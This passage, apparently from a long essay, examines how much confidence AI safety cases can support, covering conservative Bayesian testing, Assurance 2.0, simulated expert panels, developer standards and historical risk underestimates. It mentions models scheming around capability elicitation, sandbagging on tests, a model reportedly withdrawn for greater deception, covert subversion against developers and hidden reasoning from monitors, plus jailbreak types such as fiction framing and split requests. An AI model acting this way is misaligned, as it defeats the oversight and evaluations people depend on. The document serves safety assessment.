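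In their example, an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. At first, tests without failures raise her confidence. But a system with independent failures and a rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million tests. If it never fails, it becomes more likely that the test results are not independent, perhaps because all the tests are easy or because the checking process misses failures. In the extreme case, a system that passes the first test is certain to pass the rest, so a million passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

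This result partly reflects the method's pessimism, which places the assessor's confidence at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. If she thought a much lower rate was likely, a clean record would be less surprising. When she gives some probability to a fault-free system, more clean tests no longer undermine her confidence, but they may not bring it to 100%. With a 70% chance of no faults and a 10% chance of positively correlated results, her confidence would level off at about 87.5%. A few isolated failures can even help, because they show that the tests can find failures and that failures don't always cluster.

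A changed system raises a similar problem, because the clean record belongs to the old version. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a change as two unknowns and use prior knowledge about how they are related. If the assessor has good evidence that the new version is no worse, she can use some of the old record, but she needs to allow for the chance that this evidence is wrong. Suppose clean attempts have brought the invented company's bound down to 0.1 successes a year, and the company then updates its filter. If it is 99% sure that the update made nothing worse, and the rate would be at most 10 a year even if it did, the new bound is 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2, twice the threshold.

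### When the record includes failures

If the company has stated only that it is 95% confident in a rate of at most 1 in a million, one successful attack removes its bound altogether, however many clean attempts come before or after it. The worst prior consistent with that statement can put the 95% on a rate of exactly zero, which the attack rules out, and the other 5% on a rate close to 1.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the general problem for any number of failures and any number of ranges of the failure rate. They show that once a failure has occurred, the assessor has to state her confidence in at least three ranges to get a useful result. She must have reason to think that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

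They compare their method with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. For a probability of about 99% that software will handle its next 46 demands, the ordinary calculation requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Their conservative method, which uses only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If one failure occurs, the ordinary calculation requires about 9,200 demands in total. The conservative method then requires between 52,000 and 63,000, although for some choices of ranges no number of later successes is enough.

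The comparison shows how much the ordinary result depends on the exact shape of the prior, which the assessor may have chosen for convenience. A conservative assessment will not always take ten times as long, however. The starting prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, so an assessor with good evidence from design and testing could need far fewer demands.

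The quality of the failure data matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by stepping in needlessly. They find that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. The invented company would have such records if it counted its safeguards' mistakes without separating blocked harmless requests from attacks that got through.

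It would also have to detect the attacks that succeed. If it detected only half of them, it would need about 4,200 clean attempts instead of 2,100. If it could never detect some kind of attack, no number of clean attempts would provide evidence about that kind.

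## How much confidence can a whole AI safety case support?

A safety case usually depends on many claims, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The invented company's case might need five claims: that no more than 10,000 harmful attempts arrive each year, that the three safeguards rarely fail together, that outages are short, that nobody can steal the model, and that the company's tests resemble real attacks. If the claims are independent and the company is 95% confident in each, it can be only about 77% confident that all five are true.

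The service might still be safe if one of the claims is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is. So this argument supports 77% confidence, and the company would need another reason to be more confident than that.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they recommend it for decisions about AI. Barrett and colleagues applied it to part of their cyber-misuse case.

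The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step from the evidence to the top claim follows logically. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Finally, the developer records the residual doubts and decides whether to accept the risk they pose. The goal is a justification so thorough that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

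In the part of the case that Barrett and colleagues examined, the developer claims it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the system down within one more day. These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must state that condition as a side-claim. Each piece of evidence needs a side-claim too. For instance, a successful shutdown drill supports the third claim only if the drill resembles a real emergency.

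Defeaters can undermine different parts of this argument. A real emergency in which the shutdown took three days would contradict the claim. A faulty clock in the drill would discredit the evidence. If managers seemed likely to ignore the protocol when a shutdown was expensive, the drill's result would still stand but would no longer support the claim. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, regardless of the confidence figures the developer has calculated.

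Developers have an incentive to conclude that their system is safe, so Barrett and colleagues want other people to look for flaws in the safety argument, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare the two sides to a defence lawyer and a prosecutor, whose opposite biases largely cancel out. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch a missile by accident. But opposite biases don't help if neither side knows about a cause of harm.

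Assurance 2.0 also distinguishes confidence in a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. If the shutdown drill raises an assessor's confidence from 94% to 95%, the drill contributed little, and her confidence still comes mostly from what she already believed.

### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose an argument has n components, including the side-claims, and the assessor's confidence in them is p₁, p₂, … , pₙ. Her doubt about each is d = 1 − p. Assurance 2.0 offers two rules:

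product of confidences: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If the components are independent, the product of their probabilities is the probability that all of them are true. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a lower limit on that probability. This limit holds for any kind of dependence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes independence, and it is exact when no two components can be false together. The same inequality makes the sum of cut set probabilities an upper bound on the risk in a fault tree.

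One false claim is enough to break the argument, so dependence between the doubts about its claims usually helps. With seven claims and a 1% doubt about each, the total doubt is 7% if the doubts never overlap, about 6.8% if they are independent, and 1% if one underlying problem would make all seven false. Dependence does harm, however, when safeguards share a weakness.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the three steps in the seven-day claim may share staff and a budget. A skilled team would make all three claims more likely to be true. But if money spent on monitoring is no longer available for shutdown drills, the truth of one claim makes another less likely, and the product is slightly too high. When confidence in every component is high, the two rules give almost the same answer, so an analyst loses little by using the sum of doubts.

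### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues first tried the rules with made-up figures. They set confidence in the three smaller claims, given the evidence, at 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned a confidence to each side-claim. Under the product rule, confidence in the seven-day claim was about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower limit was zero.

They then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% confidence overall. The seven components are three claims based on evidence, three side-claims about that evidence, and the side-claim about delays. If the developer is equally sure of all seven, each needs about 99.3% confidence under either rule. The developer could be less sure of some components than others, but if one were at 95%, the other six would have to be certain.

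A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, and 95% may not be enough. The previous section's calculation required the invented company to be about 99.1% confident in its main claim if the worst case was 10 successes a year. The sum of doubts gives these requirements for cases of different sizes:

| Components | Confidence in each, for 95% overall | Confidence in each, for 99.1% overall |
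|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.87% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 99.998% |

A confidence of 99.3% means being wrong about once in 140 such claims. To show with 95% confidence that its judgements were that reliable, a developer would need a track record of about 420 claims of the same kind, all of which had turned out to be true. Some components don't need a track record because they follow directly from the evidence, such as a claim that a model scored below a certain level on a test. But "managers will shut the system down when they should" is a forecast about people, and Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve.

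The rules also penalise thoroughness. Adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a developer who states an assumption gets a lower figure than one who leaves it out and so, in effect, gives it a confidence of 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessor raise the result by hand to reward a more careful argument. This may correct the unfairness, but its size is subjective, and a company under pressure to release a product could use the adjustment to get the answer it wants.

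### A panel of simulated experts

One traditional source for the component figures is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, although stable answers can still be wrong.

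Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus after 1 December 2023. The model's knowledge ended in October of that year. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues think the comparison put their method at a disadvantage, because the human forecasters could use later news.

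A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the answers wouldn't help distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The panel also tended to avoid the extreme probabilities that a safety case needs. Even if the panel had given 99.3% to 100 claims and all of them had been true, the rule of three would show only that its error rate was below 3%, about four times the 0.7% doubt allowed for each component.

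Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template, a model safety case by Goemans and colleagues. The panel gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%, including that serious attacks stay undisclosed and that evaluators bias their tasks under pressure. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get around the fine-tuning testers use to bring out their abilities. If these estimates were right, the chance that none of the eight holds would be at most 27%, however they depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to mitigate most of the defeaters with further work, so the estimates describe a starting point rather than a finished case.

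Across ten runs of the procedure, the results had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, which panels of people often are not. But all 50 can make the same mistake, as can the simulated experts in the cyberattack models.

The estimates are more useful for deciding which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are likely to hold and take little effort to check. Suppose one defeater has a 70% chance of holding and takes ten days to investigate, while another has a 20% chance and takes one day. If they are independent and investigators stop once they find one that holds, starting with the quicker one takes 9 days on average, and starting with the likelier one takes 10.3. Moderate errors in the probabilities would not change this order.

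### Independent supporting arguments

The 99.3% requirement applies to arguments in which every component has to be true. Barrett and colleagues note that the result might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. If either of two arguments is enough, the claim loses its support only when both fail. With 92% confidence in each argument and independent failures, the chance that both fail is 0.64%, which leaves more than 99.3% confidence in the claim.

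Two arguments in an AI safety case could both fail because of one mistake, as could the arguments for the Large Hadron Collider's safety. If both rely on an assumption that has a 3% chance of being false, adding more arguments that rely on it cannot raise the total confidence they support above 97%.

Assurance 2.0 includes a way to judge how much a second piece of evidence adds. For a claim C and evidence E₁ and E₂:

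P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most when the claim predicts it and the first piece alone does not. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the claim after one test, and a second test is certain to pass if the claim is true. If the second test would pass only 10% of the time when the claim is false, passing it raises her confidence to about 98.9%. If it mostly repeats the first test and would pass 90% of the time even when the claim is false, her confidence rises only to about 90.9%.

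A developer could apply this to the claim that monitoring detects new attacks within a day. Barrett and colleagues imagine two sources, an automated search of criminal chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams. Together they are strong evidence if each finds attacks that the other misses, but searching the chat groups adds almost nothing if they mention only attacks that the companies have already reported.

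### Completeness and contextual doubt

A case can have excellent evidence for every stated claim and still leave out a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures in modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight control system whose developers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. They report that no accident involving a modern aircraft came from failing to check that a system met its safety requirements.

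A developer can include this doubt by adding a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. The whole argument then can't support more confidence than the developer has in that side-claim. If the invented company is 90% sure that it has listed every important route to harm, better evidence about its filter can't raise confidence in the whole case above 90%. Completeness is probably the component for which 99.3% confidence is hardest to justify.

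Assurance 2.0 sorts residual doubts into gaps in the logic, weaknesses in the evidence, and steps that are logically valid but don't suit the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt, which is doubt about outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer doesn't control. For example, even if all the invented company's tests were sound, its case could fail if a rival service closed and ten times as many attackers arrived.

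One response is to limit the case to stated conditions and watch for changes after release. Barrett and colleagues found a circularity in this approach. The cyber-misuse template relies on monitoring because nobody can evaluate in advance how well an AI would carry out attacks that don't exist yet. But if the monitoring is doubtful, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks the monitoring might miss, which are the same attacks nobody could evaluate in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. A company that can restore a damaged service within an hour doesn't need to predict what will damage it, although some harms, such as deaths, can't be reversed.

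### The case against confidence numbers

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues describe a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some proposed methods for calculating confidence could give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway also found that people who propose these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

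Of 19 practitioners interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone can reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single number.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the worst problems because it assigns probabilities only after the argument has passed a separate logical check, and because its rules are conservative. The check does prevent a high number from hiding a broken inference. But summing doubts is conservative only about how the components combine. If an assessor gives each of seven components 99.3% when 95% would be justified, the rule gives 95% overall, although the evidence guarantees only 65%.

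They also accept that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to see where more work would help. This use is more defensible, as long as the versions contain the same claims. If one version states more of its assumptions, the comparison favours the less thorough one.

Barrett and colleagues make a different defence. They found it hard to get credible numbers, but they think that producing them leads to a better safety case. Someone who has to assign a probability to "the drill resembles a real emergency" first has to notice that the case relies on it. This is plausible, but their evidence is their own experience with one small fragment. A list of assumptions and defeaters might also bring most of the same benefit without probabilities.

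A developer can also include a probability in the claim itself. For example, it could claim that the yearly probability of damage above a certain amount is at most 1%, rather than that the system poses no cyber risk. Confidence in this weaker claim can be higher, and the developer has to argue for the 1% openly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach whenever the aim is to support a particular probability. Doubt about the argument remains, and the decision still has to account for it separately.

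### Evidence from the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection than the arithmetic, which is that most AI safety cases argue after development that a system is safe to release because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers test their engines too, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of the decisions they made while designing and building it. In established industries, work on the safety case starts with development and continues until the system goes out of use.

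Some critics argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if they leave out the practices behind that success. The result could be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

They also criticize the cyber-misuse template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues partly fixed this by breaking the claim into smaller ones and stating the side-claims, but their fragment is still mostly about what happens after release.

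The criticism matters for confidence because a development record can provide a different kind of evidence from a test. Suppose a developer removes material about biological weapons from the training data and later finds that the model does badly on a biology test. The model might be hiding its ability, which would explain the low score but not the record of what the developer removed. The two pieces of evidence can therefore support each other, which raises confidence under the formula above.

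The comparison with engines is limited because AI developers understand much less about how their design decisions affect behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers rarely know how a learned system will operate in every circumstance. Development records may therefore justify less confidence in an AI model than in an engine, but this lack of understanding is also a reason not to rely on tests alone. A case that covers the system's whole life contains more claims, so both combination rules would give it a lower score than a case based only on tests.

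### Verbal standards in current practice

Developers mostly express their standards in words rather than numbers. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that takes place before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An outsider can't tell from either phrase how much risk the company would accept or how sure it has to be.

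OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover an earlier decision, whether to start or continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

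*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

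This procedure closely resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and it can work without a confidence figure. But reviewers who read the same document and share the same assumptions can miss the same flaw, just as safeguards can miss the same attack. The dissenting report should make this less likely, provided its author has access to evidence the training team did not select.

Some of the guidelines do call for numbers. The Indian Express reports that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds that block a run. Such a threshold is useful because the company commits to it before seeing the result. But it applies to one measurement, and someone still has to judge how much a good result adds to confidence in the whole case.

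A developer can also decide whether to release a model by comparing it with its predecessor. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays a report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment and was more deceptive. Such a result can be a good reason to stop, even without an absolute estimate of risk. But an improvement would not show that the new model is safe enough, because the previous one might not have been.

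Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the underlying claims. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and that their first assessments complement the company's safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers. There are four claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

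If all four claims had to be true and Apollo were 95% confident in each, the four 5% doubts would add up to 20%, so its confidence that all four are true should be at least 80%. But the claims are not equally important. If a model could hide its reasoning, a lack of visible subversion in tests and internal use would mean much less, so a reason to doubt the fourth claim would also weaken the evidence for the second and third. An assessor should therefore not treat the second, third and fourth claims as independent support until she has good evidence for the fourth.

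Regulators have also used verbal standards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers to include an appropriate safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the model's abilities, the assessment and the safeguards, and the developer may consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A margin can serve as an error bound only if the developer can show that the error is no larger than the margin.

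InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a more recent proposal, in which OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit could determine when a company has to present its proof, but not how much confidence the proof has to support.

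## Can risk from factors nobody has identified be bounded?

Nobody can calculate the risk from an unidentified cause, so any limit on it has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on a list of causes. Developers can compare past risk estimates with what happened to see how wrong such estimates tend to be, and they can use a log of failures to see how often new kinds still turn up. Some disasters would have left visible traces whatever caused them, so the absence of those traces is evidence that such disasters have been rare. A developer can also limit the damage from a failure without knowing how likely the failure is.

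### Predicted and actual risk

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett note that space projects routinely keep reserves of money, time and weight, but traditionally keep none for the calculated probability of disaster. To size such a margin, they use a factor K, the total risk divided by the risk from causes that analysts knew and understood. If K is 5, the causes that analysts missed or underestimated add four times the known risk.

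After NASA lost the crews of the Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia, analysts used what they had learned from both accidents to reconstruct the risk at each launch, and got about 1 in 12 for the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues then repeated the calculation as if neither accident had happened. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the reconstructed risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted.

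Nobody had made that detailed assessment, and some of the estimates people did make were much worse. In 1982, consultants used engineering judgement to put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, about 80 to 800 times lower than the reconstructed figure. A year later, another firm relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. The reconstructed figure may be too high, since a risk of 1 in 12 on every flight would have given only a 12% chance of the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident.

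Both Shuttle accidents had causes that engineers already knew about but underestimated. In one, rubber seals failed in the cold, and in the other, foam from the fuel tank damaged the orbiter. The Shuttle's record is therefore mainly evidence about underestimated causes, and weaker evidence about unidentified ones.

Other rockets show a similar pattern. Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. For the four systems that Benjamin and colleagues studied most closely, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each new cause once it had produced a failure. From these histories, they suggest the following values of K for a new system:

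| Conditions | K | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | About 2 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety | About 3 | Atlas |
| Significant time pressure, new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 5 | Space Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Up to 10 | Soyuz and Molniya |

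The value for Delta is somewhat cautious, because the measured K was about 1. After 125 flights, K can fall to 1 if the failure rate has clearly levelled off.

An analyst uses the table by dividing the risk threshold by K and comparing the result with the known risk. Suppose the invented company uses a K of 10 because it is developing new technology, perhaps under extreme time pressure. Its threshold of 0.1 successes a year then becomes 0.01, which equals its estimate of the known risk, so the service would just pass.

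But the table doesn't apply to this estimate. Benjamin and colleagues restrict it to risks that come from a full assessment and are consistent with the results for similar systems with long operating records. They exclude assessments that knowingly leave out important sources of risk, and the company's estimate leaves out theft, outages and shared weaknesses. A shared weakness alone could multiply the estimate by 1,000.

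Few AI developers could meet the condition. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that current methods often rely on selective testing and frequently make no serious attempt to assess the set of pathways to harm. AI systems, unlike rockets, also have attackers looking for their weaknesses. The spaceflight record is a good reason to expect an AI risk estimate to be too low, but we can't use it to work out how large the correction should be.

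### The record of nuclear reactors

The invented company's calculation has a real precedent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that in 1966 General Electric estimated that its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. By the end of 2012, accidents at five commercial reactors had released large amounts of radioactive material in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, a rate more than 300 times General Electric's estimate.

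Three of those reactors were at Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

The first modern full-scale assessment, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, did much better. It predicted one core-melt accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three in 15,080 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. They attribute only Fukushima to a cause that analysts already knew. The study had left out poor control-room instruments, a factor at Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions that no risk analysis of the time covered.

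Three accidents are too few to show that the factor is four. If the study's rate had been right, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents, and a 95% interval for the factor runs from about 0.8 to 12. The study also covered American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Raju counts every reactor separately and includes smaller meltdowns, which gives eight accidents, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years, ten times the study's prediction. The manufacturers' figures for three newer designs range from 1 to 7 accidents in 10 million reactor-years, and Raju finds the observed rate about 700 to 5,000 times higher.

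None of the eight accidents happened in the newer designs, which may be safer. But Raju argues that even if safety has improved exponentially, the accident record is virtually impossible to reconcile with the manufacturers' figures. His comparison is a good reason to distrust very low estimates. The Reactor Safety Study is a better guide to the size of the error, because it assessed reactors closer in age to those that had accidents.

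Experts disagreed about the study's error bounds. A review committee called them "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites an industry report's assessment that they were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

### Errors larger than the stated uncertainty

Repeated scientific measurements provide much more evidence about the accuracy of error bars than rare accidents do. If errors follow a bell curve, a much more precise second measurement should fall more than two standard errors from the first only about 5% of the time.

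In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new value was more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one, which should happen 2% of the time. According to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999), it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

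In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old and new measurements in three areas of particle and nuclear physics. Between 15% and 30% of the new values were more than two standard errors from the old ones. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, roughly 700 times the share a bell curve predicts. He recommends widening the ranges in risk assessments to reflect how large past errors turned out to be. For physical measurements, a 95% range would extend 3.8 standard errors on each side instead of about 2.

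To exclude major mistakes, he dropped every case from his data in which the old value was ten or more standard errors off. When he applied the same limit to United Nations population forecasts, he kept only 114 of 164 countries. A safety case needs to allow for the large errors that this limit removes.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and calculated how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than five standard errors. If errors followed a bell curve, this would happen less than once in a million comparisons. It happened in 2% of comparisons in medicine, about 8% for physical constants, and 12% when several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing what answer to expect.

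In these fields, disagreements of more than ten standard errors were only about three to seven times less common than those of more than five. Doubling a safety margin may therefore still leave a considerable part of the remaining risk outside it. A margin based on past errors can support a claim at some level of confidence, but the actual error could still exceed it.

Some forecasters estimate their uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of meteorologists, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. An AI developer gets similar feedback about common failures, such as a model answering a request it should refuse, and could use it to improve its estimates. It gets almost no feedback about catastrophes. A developer could record a prediction before each release and compare it with what happens, but a good record on common failures wouldn't show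 that its estimates of rare ones are equally good.

### Estimating how often new types of failure appear

A log of failures can provide evidence about types that are not in it yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

probability that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of failures observed, and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

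If the failures all come from the same process, each was equally likely to have come last. The last failure was of a new type only if no other failure in the log shares its type. A fraction n₁/n of the failures meet this condition, so that is a natural estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

In the invented example, the AI's trained refusals fail on 1 attempt in 100, or about 100 times a year. Suppose the company sorts a year's failures like this:

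| Type of attempt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Request presented as fiction | 40 |
| Request in a rare language | 25 |
| Request split into harmless-looking parts | 18 |
| Request in code | 9 |
| Two other types, seen twice each | 4 |
| Four other types, seen once each | 4 |

The estimate is 4/100, so about 4 of next year's 100 failures should be of types not in the table. The standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 9%.

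This shows that the company's list is fairly complete for common failures of the refusals, but not that the service is safe. Four failures in 10,000 attempts is 40 times the threshold, and the company has no evidence about whether the filter and the monitor would stop types of attack that nobody has seen.

The company would prefer to apply the formula to attempts that get past all three safeguards, but it expects only one per century. With no observations, the formula gives 0/0. After one success, it gives 1/1, which would mean that the next success is certain to be of a new type. The method therefore gives no useful answer for the rare, severe failures that a safety case is mostly about.

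The estimate can be zero even when unseen types of failure remain. If every type in the log had appeared at least twice, n₁ would be zero, but a type that causes 1% of failures would still have a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 100 failures. The formula also does not account for severity, so this 1% could include all the serious failures.

The estimate depends on how the company defines a type. It is 100% if the company describes the failures in enough detail to make all 100 unique, and zero if it labels them all "refusal failed". The company should therefore define its types before it looks at the log.

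The main assumption is that future failures come from the same process as past ones. Ord and colleagues describe a search routine in Java's standard libraries that contained an error for nine years before anyone found it. The error appeared only when the routine searched very large lists, so a log from small lists would not have shown it. A safety measure can also introduce a new danger. To comply with a workplace safety rule, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, and more debris hit the orbiter. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

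Attackers make the assumption even less realistic. If the company fixes all ten types in its log, every later failure will be of a new type. If attackers didn't change their behaviour, the refusals would fail about 4 times a year instead of 100. But people whose methods no longer work will look for others, and anyone who finds one can publish it. A type that had never appeared could then become the most common within days.

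### Evidence that needs no list of causes

Physicists used evidence from cosmic rays to argue that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than a collider can provide. CERN's 2008 safety review concluded that cosmic rays had already produced about as many such collisions on Earth as 100,000 of the Large Hadron Collider's research programmes would, without destroying the planet.

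This argument doesn't require a list of dangerous particles. If collisions of this kind could destroy a planet, even by a mechanism no physicist has imagined, they would have had many chances to do so. Taken at face value, the rule of three would put the risk from one research programme below 3 in 100,000.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than this suggests because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, people would find that their own planet had survived even if such collisions had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 planets like ours. They therefore used the date when the Earth formed as evidence instead. If a catastrophe that could destroy any region of space at any time were common, few regions would last long enough for late-forming planets to develop intelligent life, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. If it struck each region once in 100 million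 years on average, a planet that formed 2 billion years later than another would be about 500 million times less likely to survive to the same age. The Earth formed fairly late, so such a high rate is very unlikely.

They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Their limit of one in a trillion per year for a collider follows from this only if natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as the collider's.

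Collider collisions also differ from natural ones in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits an almost stationary atom, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A collider's beams meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. If cosmic rays created tiny black holes with no electric charge, these might fly straight through the Earth, while some created in a collider might stay inside it and grow.

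Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this possibility in 2008. Their argument is the last of the three safety arguments listed earlier, and it applies if black holes neither decay nor keep an electric charge. They considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. According to their calculations, a black hole trapped in the Earth would either take billions of years to do any damage or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

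This evidence also mostly avoids observer selection, because humans would still be here if a distant white dwarf had disappeared. But it requires a theory of how black holes form, stop and grow. The original argument covered every possible product of a collision, while this one covers only black holes. Physicists would need a separate argument for some other slow, neutral product that nobody has thought of.

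Comparable evidence about AI would need many past cases that were at least as dangerous as the planned one, and in which people would have noticed the harmful outcome. A developer could point to the many requests that earlier models have answered without a catastrophe. That record is evidence about unidentified causes too, but only for those models and the ways people used them. If the new model is more capable, the past cases were less demanding than the new one, as cosmic rays would be for a collider that exceeded their energy.

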